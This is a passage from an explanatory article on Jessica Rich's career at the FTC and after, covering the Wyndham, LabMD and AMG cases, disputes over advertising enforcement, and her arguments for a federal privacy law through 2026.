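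Ohlhausen and Rich disagreed less than this suggests. Ohlhausen accepted that injury could be likely rather than actual, and that it could go beyond money. She cited reports of suicides after hackers exposed the users of Ashley Madison, a dating site for people seeking affairs. By September 2017 she was listing intrusion and damage to reputation among the injuries the FTC should consider, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Says Its Focus Must Be on Instances of Real Harm* (2017). Rich didn't think a focus on harm would necessarily weaken the privacy program. She told Carson (2017), in *Jessica Rich on successes, unfinished business at FTC*, that Tim Muris had also stressed harm when he chaired the agency, in "one of our most productive times in privacy and security."

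What remained was the question of how much risk is enough, or what Rich called the "quantum of risk."

### Wyndham and LabMD in court

Two companies took that question to court instead of settling. Wyndham, a hotel group, was the easier case for the FTC. Hackers broke into its systems three times in 2008 and 2009 and stole the payment card details of more than 619,000 people, which led to at least $10.6 million in fraud. The FTC alleged that Wyndham let hotels store card details in readable text and failed to look for malicious software from the earlier attacks. At one hotel, the user name and password for remote access were both "micros," the name of the company that developed the system.

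In *Federal Trade Commission v. Wyndham Worldwide Corporation* (2015), the Third Circuit upheld the FTC's authority to treat weak security as unfair and rejected Wyndham's argument that it had lacked fair notice of what the law required. In a passage that TeachPrivacy quotes, the court said that unfairness cases usually involve completed harm but can rest on likely injury. This only partly supports Rich's view, because thieves had already used the Wyndham data and the court did not have to decide how likely an injury must be. The court also ruled at an early stage, when judges assume that the allegations are true.

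LabMD, a cancer testing laboratory, had a much better argument about harm. In 2005 someone, probably the billing manager, installed the file-sharing program LimeWire on the manager's work computer and set her documents folder to be shared. From 2007 to 2008 the folder held a file with the names, Social Security numbers and other details of 9,300 people. Two to five million users were on the network at any time.

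A security company called Tiversa downloaded the file and tried to sell LabMD its services, falsely claiming that the file was spreading. LabMD refused. In 2009 Tiversa arranged for the FTC to receive the file, and the FTC issued a complaint in August 2013, two months after Rich became director.

An administrative law judge dismissed the complaint because the FTC had not shown that LabMD's security had caused substantial injury or was likely to. The commissioners reversed his decision in July 2016. They held that the disclosure was itself a privacy harm, and that leaving the file exposed was likely to cause substantial injury. According to Paul Hastings' *11th Circuit to FTC*, they reasoned that a large possible injury can be enough even if the chance of it is low.

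LabMD appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, which suspended the order in 2016. Mondaq's *11th Circuit Better Defines FTC's Unfair Standard* interpreted the suspension as a sign that the judges wanted more than a generalized fear of harm. In June 2018, however, they struck down the order for a different reason. In *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission*, Tjoflat (2018) agreed with LabMD that the order was unenforceable because it did not tell the company to stop any particular unfair practice. Instead, the order told LabMD to rebuild its security to meet "an indeterminable standard of reasonableness," a phrase quoted by the Washington Legal Foundation (2018), which had supported Wyndham in the earlier case.

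Sullivan & Cromwell told clients in *Eleventh Circuit Vacates FTC Cease and Desist Order* that the court had avoided the central question of whether the FTC could act on weak security without tangible harm. The ruling did more damage to the FTC's usual remedy, used since BJ's Wholesale in 2005, of ordering companies to run "reasonable" security programs without specifying each measure.

Tjoflat also wrote that a practice that causes injury is unfair only if it also offends a policy already established in a statute, the common law or the Constitution. The Third Circuit had quoted the FTC's 1980 policy statement, under which unjustified consumer injury can be enough by itself. The two courts thus gave companies different accounts of unfairness.

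### Was advertising enforcement too aggressive?

Critics made a similar complaint about advertising, saying the FTC was punishing companies without weighing what consumers would lose. *Consumer Protection at the FTC and the CFPB* (Cooper, Muris and Zywicki, 2017) argued that the agency had abandoned long-standing practice. Muris was the former chair whose record Rich had praised.

Critics objected that the FTC now brought cases when only a "significant minority" of consumers might misread an advertisement. Studies of brief messages had found that 20% to 30% of people misunderstood some part of them, so almost any advertisement could fail. A footnote in the FTC's 1983 policy statement does allow such cases, but the critics said the footnote had "swallowed the standard." They also objected to the FTC demanding refunds from established advertisers when experts disagreed about the evidence.

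They also complained that the FTC had sometimes required two randomized clinical trials to support health claims, which they considered excessive for most products. They pointed out that people use parachutes even though no randomized trials have tested them.

The best-known example was POM Wonderful, which sold pomegranate juice. The commission imposed the two-trial requirement in January 2013, when Rich was still running Financial Practices. A federal appeals court rejected it in 2015, as Ohlhausen had urged. The settlements over two phone apps for checking moles came while Rich was bureau director. Ohlhausen agreed that the developers had made some unsupported claims, but she objected that the orders required them to prove their apps were as accurate as a dermatologist, which they had never claimed.

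When Kestenbaum asked Rich about the criticism, she replied that her cases had targeted dangerous claims about opioid addiction, alcoholism, autism and cancerous moles, among other things. She said that for every case the FTC brought, there were hundreds it lacked the resources to bring. She also said the agency should try to recover the money when companies charged a lot for bogus products. This is a good defense of policing health claims, but it doesn't answer the narrower objection about how much proof the FTC should demand.

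### AMG and the end of refunds under Section 13(b)

The FTC soon lost its main way of getting money back for consumers. Section 13(b) of the FTC Act lets the agency ask a federal court for an injunction, and for decades courts had accepted that a judge who could stop a fraud could also make the company repay its customers. This let the FTC freeze assets and seek refunds in a single lawsuit, without an administrative case first.

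The largest of these court judgments was against AMG Services, a payday lending operation. The FTC sued in 2012, when Rich was running Financial Practices, and won $1.3 billion in 2016, when she was director. Scott Tucker, who controlled the business, appealed to the Supreme Court.

In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*, the Supreme Court ruled unanimously in April 2021 that Section 13(b) of the FTC Act does not authorize refunds. The section mentions injunctions but not money. Other parts of the Act allow refunds under certain conditions, and the justices thought Congress was unlikely to have included those conditions if the FTC could avoid them by using Section 13(b).

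The Court did not question that Tucker's business had deceived borrowers. Critics of Rich's advertising cases had wanted to limit refunds mainly to fraud, but the Court ended refunds under Section 13(b) even in fraud cases. The FTC can still go straight to court for refunds if a company breaks one of its specific rules. Otherwise it must usually win an administrative case first, then persuade a court that the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. In Rich's time the FTC could win a large judgment much faster, which must have made the companies that settled more willing to pay.

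### Her departure

On February 7, 2017, the day after the Vizio case, the FTC announced that Rich would leave on February 17. Ohlhausen called her a "pioneer in consumer protection" and said that many of the agency's programs bore "her indelible mark."

Pesach Lattin, a trade blogger, wrote in *FTC Legend Jessica Rich Joins Consumer Reports* that the Trump administration had "forced out" Rich, but he gave no source or details. Rich had told *American Banker* that leaving was a normal result of a presidential election because a new chair chooses new bureau directors, according to PYMNTS's *FTC's Head Of The Consumer Protection Bureau Jessica Rich Steps Down*. MediaPost also called this customary, noting that her predecessor, David Vladeck, had left several weeks before the chair he served under resigned.

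Her account is the more convincing one, though the change was probably not her choice. Mike Zaneis, who ran an advertising industry group, told AdExchanger (*Jessica Rich, Advertising's Top Cop, Steps Down From The FTC*) that career officials who accept the top job know they can lose it when power changes hands.

Ohlhausen named Thomas Pahl, a lawyer in private practice, as acting director, according to Kelley Drye's *FTC Announces Changes at the Helm of the Bureau of Consumer Protection*. Pahl had been one of Rich's assistant directors when she took over Financial Practices. Rich said she expected the vast majority of the bureau's work to continue and she did not yet know what she would do next.

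## What has she done and argued for since leaving the FTC?

On May 3, 2017, within three months of Rich's departure from the FTC, Consumer Reports (2017) named her vice president of consumer policy and mobilization, to work on subjects from data privacy to health care costs and food safety. She oversaw dozens of staff and led Consumers Union, the division that campaigned for stronger consumer laws. Consumer Reports accepts no advertising and pays for every product it tests, so few employers could have been more independent of the companies she had regulated.

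That September, Rich testified to the Senate on behalf of an organization that had sometimes wanted the FTC to be tougher. She cited its comments on settlements with used-car dealers, including CarMax, that had advertised cars as safe despite open recalls. The FTC had reached those settlements while she ran the bureau.

She was more concerned about proposals to weaken the agency. A House committee proposal would have capped consent orders at eight years and made the FTC justify keeping any non-fraud order for more than five. Rich objected that this would make it harder to prevent repeat offenses. In a later example of such an offense, Facebook agreed in July 2019 to pay $5 billion for breaking its November 2011 settlement, which was by then well over five years old but still within the proposed eight-year cap.

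### Advising the advertising industry

Rich left Consumer Reports in 2018 and became an independent consultant. Her best-known client was Privacy for America, a coalition led by trade associations for advertisers, advertising agencies and online advertising companies. It launched on April 8, 2019, according to the Coalition for Healthcare Communication's *“Privacy for America” Formed to Tackle Data Privacy Protections, Legislation* (2019). The associations' members included Google and Facebook, according to Morning Consult's *Ad Industry Trade Groups Unite in New Privacy-Focused Lobbying Effort*. The FTC had brought privacy cases against both companies.

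The ad industry had largely argued for self-regulation until 2018. Then California passed a broad privacy law, and the industry began asking Congress for a national law that would override state ones, according to MediaPost's *Ad Industry Unveils Wish List For Privacy Legislation*. In its launch announcement, carried in HispanicAd's *New “Privacy for America” Coalition Calls for Strong Data Privacy Protections*, the Privacy for America coalition introduced Rich as an adviser who would bring a consumer protection and law enforcement perspective, and proposed a new data protection bureau inside the FTC.

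In December 2019, Privacy for America (2019) released a detailed framework for the law it wanted. Its main provisions were:

- Companies could not use personal data to decide who gets a job, credit, insurance or housing, except as existing laws allow, or to charge people more because of characteristics such as race or religion.
- They would need express consent to use sensitive data, such as health, financial, biometric and location information.
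- They could use other personal data, including web-browsing histories, unless people opted out.
- People could see and delete the data a company held about them, and move some of it to another service.
- The FTC would get more staff and more power to write rules, and state attorneys general would help with enforcement.

The framework would also have overridden similar state laws enacted after June 2018 and extended the FTC's authority to nonprofits and common carriers, according to CPO Magazine's *Proposed internet privacy legislative framework backed by US tech and marketing giants*.

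Rich says in her CV that she persuaded the coalition to publicly support stronger consumer protections than it ever had. That is plausible, though the industry had only just given up on self-regulation and so had supported few such protections until then. Some of the provisions match what she had asked the Senate for in 2017. Giving the FTC power over nonprofits and common carriers would have placed little burden on advertisers, because it would mostly have affected others. More rulemaking power was a bigger concession, since businesses could not know in advance what rules the FTC would write.

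MediaPost found that the framework largely mirrored the industry's own code, which already called for consent for sensitive data and an opt-out for other data. A law would have added penalties and applied to companies that ignored the code. But four Democratic senators had just proposed a stricter rule that would require companies to get consent before using browsing data to target advertisements.

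Consumer Reports, Rich's former employer, wanted to go further still. Its *Model State Privacy Act* would limit data collection and sharing to what a company reasonably needs to provide the service a customer asked for. People would not have to act to stop advertisers from tracking them, as they would under the coalition's framework. The model act would also let individuals sue.

The coalition said its framework would not rely on notice and choice, in which companies disclose their data practices and consumers decide whether to accept them. The outright bans are consistent with that claim, but an opt-out for browsing data is still notice and choice. Rich had told Kestenbaum in 2017 that it was "absurd" to put that burden on consumers, so the opt-out fits poorly with her argument.

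### Georgetown and the fight over refunds

In February 2020 Rich became a distinguished fellow at Georgetown Law's Institute for Technology Law and Policy, where her work included advocacy, speaking and teaching. A year later she testified to a House subcommittee about fraud during the pandemic. By then the FTC had received about 338,000 complaints related to COVID-19, with reported losses of almost $320 million.

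*Statement of Jessica L. Rich* (Rich, 2021) deals mostly with the FTC's power to obtain refunds under Section 13(b), a power the Supreme Court ended two months later in the AMG case. Rich told the subcommittee that a loss in court would be "devastating," but that Congress could restore the power regardless of what it had originally intended the section to mean.

She used two old cases to show how long refunds took when the FTC had to win an administrative order before going to court for money. Customers of Figgie International waited 12 years. Customers of Telebrands, which sold a bogus weight-loss device, waited eight, even though the company eventually settled. By then a company may have spent the money, and the FTC may not be able to find the customers.

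Rich also proposed that the FTC write rules against clear, recurring kinds of deception, such as pretending to represent the government, because it can still seek refunds when a company breaks a specific rule. She did not think rules could fill the whole gap. The Volkswagen case, for example, rested on Section 5 alone, and few people would have thought to write a rule against software that cheats emissions tests.

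In *Additional Questions for the Record*, her written answers after the hearing, Rich (2021) suggested giving the FTC broader power to seek civil penalties and putting the penalties, which otherwise go to the Treasury, into a fund to pay refunds. She also wanted stronger powers against companies that help fraudsters, since the FTC generally had to prove such cases under its unfairness authority. Congress had not restored refunds under Section 13(b) when she next testified, in March 2023.

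In her 2021 testimony, Rich also blamed weak privacy law for the public's reluctance to use contact-tracing apps, which alerted people who had been near someone with COVID-19. She had made the same argument a week earlier in an article for the Brookings Institution, a think tank. She cited surveys in which Americans gave privacy as a main reason for refusing the apps. The surveys are good evidence of distrust, but they cannot show that a privacy law would have changed people's minds.

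The article was one of several in which she called for stronger privacy law. Her CV also lists pieces for *Wired* in 2018, the *New York Times* in 2019 and Brookings again in January 2021. The *Times* piece, "Give the FTC Some Teeth to Guard Our Privacy," appeared after the advertising coalition launched and before it released its framework.

### Kelley Drye and her present post

Rich joined the privacy and advertising practices at Kelley Drye in September 2021, along with Laura Riposo VanDruff, a former FTC colleague who came from AT&T. Rich kept her Georgetown fellowship. At the firm, she advised the kind of companies she had once investigated, and the firm said her experience would help clients prepare for new privacy laws.

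It is unclear whether Rich still works at Kelley Drye. She did when she testified to the House in March 2023, but the version of the 2021 announcement now on the firm's website mentions only VanDruff. The managing partner originally praised Rich for bringing "unmatched" experience, and the current version applies that praise to VanDruff. Law firms often remove former colleagues from their websites, so Rich may have left.

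### Why she wants a federal privacy law

In the 2017 interview, Rich said the problem with notice and choice was that people would have to read hundreds of privacy policies as they went about their day, and that they had never heard of most of the companies collecting their data. She told Kestenbaum that it would be better to limit what companies may do with data, but that this would need clear rules and probably a new law. In the meantime, she suggested strong enforcement, apps to help people manage their choices, and product ratings for privacy and security, similar to the ratings Consumer Reports already gave cars and appliances.

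In testimony to the House in March 2023, Rich argued that Section 5 was a poor fit for privacy because it had developed around ordinary sales, in which a customer pays for something and does not get what she expected. She gave the example of someone buying a sweater, who is thinking about how it looks, how it fits and what it is made of, not whether the shop stores card numbers securely or sells customer data.

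Suppose a shop sells a customer's purchase history to a data broker. A deception charge would depend on whether this was material to her decision to buy. She may care about privacy and still have bought the same sweater had she known. The FTC has an easier case if the shop promised not to sell her data, because it presumes that express promises are material. Even then, a commissioner may disagree, as Joshua Wright did over Nomi's written promise of an opt-out. If the shop promised nothing, the FTC has to argue that the shop's silence misled her.

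An unfairness charge would raise the question of injury, because the buyer may have no measurable loss. Under the FTC's policy statement, emotional impact and other subjective harms do not ordinarily make a practice unfair. Rich also cited TransUnion v. Ramirez, a 2021 Supreme Court decision that a risk of future harm alone does not give people standing to sue in privacy class actions. That ruling was about private plaintiffs, but companies will probably use similar reasoning against the FTC.

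The FTC has a better case if the shop leaves card numbers unprotected, because stolen numbers lead to fraud, as they did at BJ's and Wyndham. Section 5 therefore works better against poor security than against the sale of data.

Rich pointed out that Section 5 also gives companies little guidance in advance. It does not list the choices they must offer or the uses of data they must avoid. Refusing a customer's request to see or delete her data is not clearly deceptive or unfair. Companies have accepted some duties of this kind in settlements, but a settlement can require more than the law does.

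She was franker about the FTC's weaknesses in her 2023 testimony than in 2017, when she told Kestenbaum it would be "very odd" not to recognize privacy harm as actionable. The two positions are compatible, since a harm can be actionable and still be hard to prove. But a company fighting the FTC in court would find the testimony useful.

### Why the FTC cannot easily write the rules itself

In August 2022 the FTC began trying to write general privacy rules without waiting for Congress. It had to use Magnuson-Moss rulemaking, a procedure that Congress deliberately made difficult after deciding that the agency had overreached in the 1970s, especially by proposing to ban television food advertising to children.

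Most federal agencies can propose a rule, take comments and issue it. Under Magnuson-Moss, the FTC must also:

- ask for comments before it proposes a rule, and again afterward;
- hold public hearings if interested parties ask for them;
- prove that each practice it wants to regulate is unfair or deceptive, and that it is prevalent;
- defend the final rule under a stricter standard of court review.

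Rich cited research by law professor Jeffrey Lubbers, who found that these rules took almost six years on average, compared with less than a year under the ordinary procedure. Two early ones, on consumer credit and used cars, took about nine years each.

The privacy rulemaking would probably be slower than most. The FTC's first request for comment contained 95 questions and drew more than 11,000 responses. Rich said that to match the bill Congress had considered in 2022, the agency would have to prove its case against dozens of separate practices, with the same difficulties over materiality and injury that it already faced under Section 5. Any final rule still could not cover nonprofits or common carriers.

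The commission had voted in 2021 to drop some steps it had itself added to the procedure, but Congress had written most of the requirements into law. Rich noted that the three Democratic commissioners who started the rulemaking had said or implied that they would back away from it if Congress passed a comprehensive law. Christine Wilson, a Republican commissioner, dissented because she thought Congress should act instead.

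### The dispute over state laws

Rich also argued that differing state laws confuse consumers and force businesses to spend heavily on lawyers. Five states had comprehensive privacy laws when she testified in 2023, and more were on the way. A federal law can make the rules uniform only if it overrides state laws (preemption). Rich said Congress should decide whether to preempt state laws and whether individuals should be able to sue, the two questions that had held up legislation for years.

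Many privacy advocates want a federal law but reject broad preemption of state laws, because some of those laws are stronger than anything Congress is likely to pass. *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026* (Quinlan, 2026) reports that a 2024 federal bill would have overridden Illinois's law on biometric data and Washington State's law on health data. Public Citizen's *Privacy and Digital Rights for All* calls for a national minimum that states can exceed and a right for individuals to sue.

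Others think the advocates' version would regulate too much. Americans for Prosperity's *It's Time for Federal Privacy Legislation* supports preemption but calls for a law that focuses on practices that injure people, without restricting data collection or giving the FTC broad power to write rules. That approach would bring back a dispute about harm that dates from Rich's time as director.

Kerry, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the gaps*, proposed a compromise in which federal law would override conflicting state laws and individuals could sue. Each side would make an important concession, since businesses would face private lawsuits and states would lose some of their freedom to go further than federal law.

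A minimum standard would still bring some of the benefits Rich described, by protecting people in states without a privacy law and giving the FTC clearer powers. It would help companies that operate nationwide much less, because they would still have to follow every stricter state law. Her case for strong protection is therefore easier to defend than her case for uniformity, at least until she says which state protections she would give up.

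### Where her causes stand in late 2026

Congress has not passed a comprehensive privacy law. Bipartisan efforts failed in 2022 and 2024, and in April 2026 Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, introduced the SECURE Data Act. At a hearing in June, supporters said 22 states now had privacy laws, according to IANS's *US privacy bill triggers clash over AI and data* (2026). The privacy group EPIC told the committee in its *Testimony on H.R. 8413, the SECURE Data Act* that weak rules combined with broad preemption would be worse than no federal law.

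In September, Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the IAPP told Quinlan that the chance of a federal law passing before the end of the year was "vanishingly small." Oklahoma, Louisiana and Alabama have passed laws that take effect in 2027, and Vermont's takes effect in 2028. Each new law strengthens Rich's complaint about the patchwork, but also gives another state a law that preemption could override.

In 2017 Rich told senators that the FTC needed to be "strong and independent." The Supreme Court has since ruled 6–3 in Trump v. Slaughter that the president can dismiss the agency's commissioners without cause. The majority reasoned that the FTC exercises executive power when it writes rules, decides cases and sues companies, and that the Constitution gives the president control over that power, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal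 Protections* (2026).

A privacy law that gave the FTC more power would now give the president more power too. Justice Gorsuch and the three dissenters suggested that Congress might never have given agencies such broad authority if it had known they would lose their independence. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress could still require a minimum number of commissioners, or more than a simple majority, before an agency acts. Such rules could preserve some influence for the minority party but could also slow enforcement.

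The Court did not decide whether the president can directly fire officials whom agency heads appoint, a group that may include the director of the Bureau of Consumer Protection.
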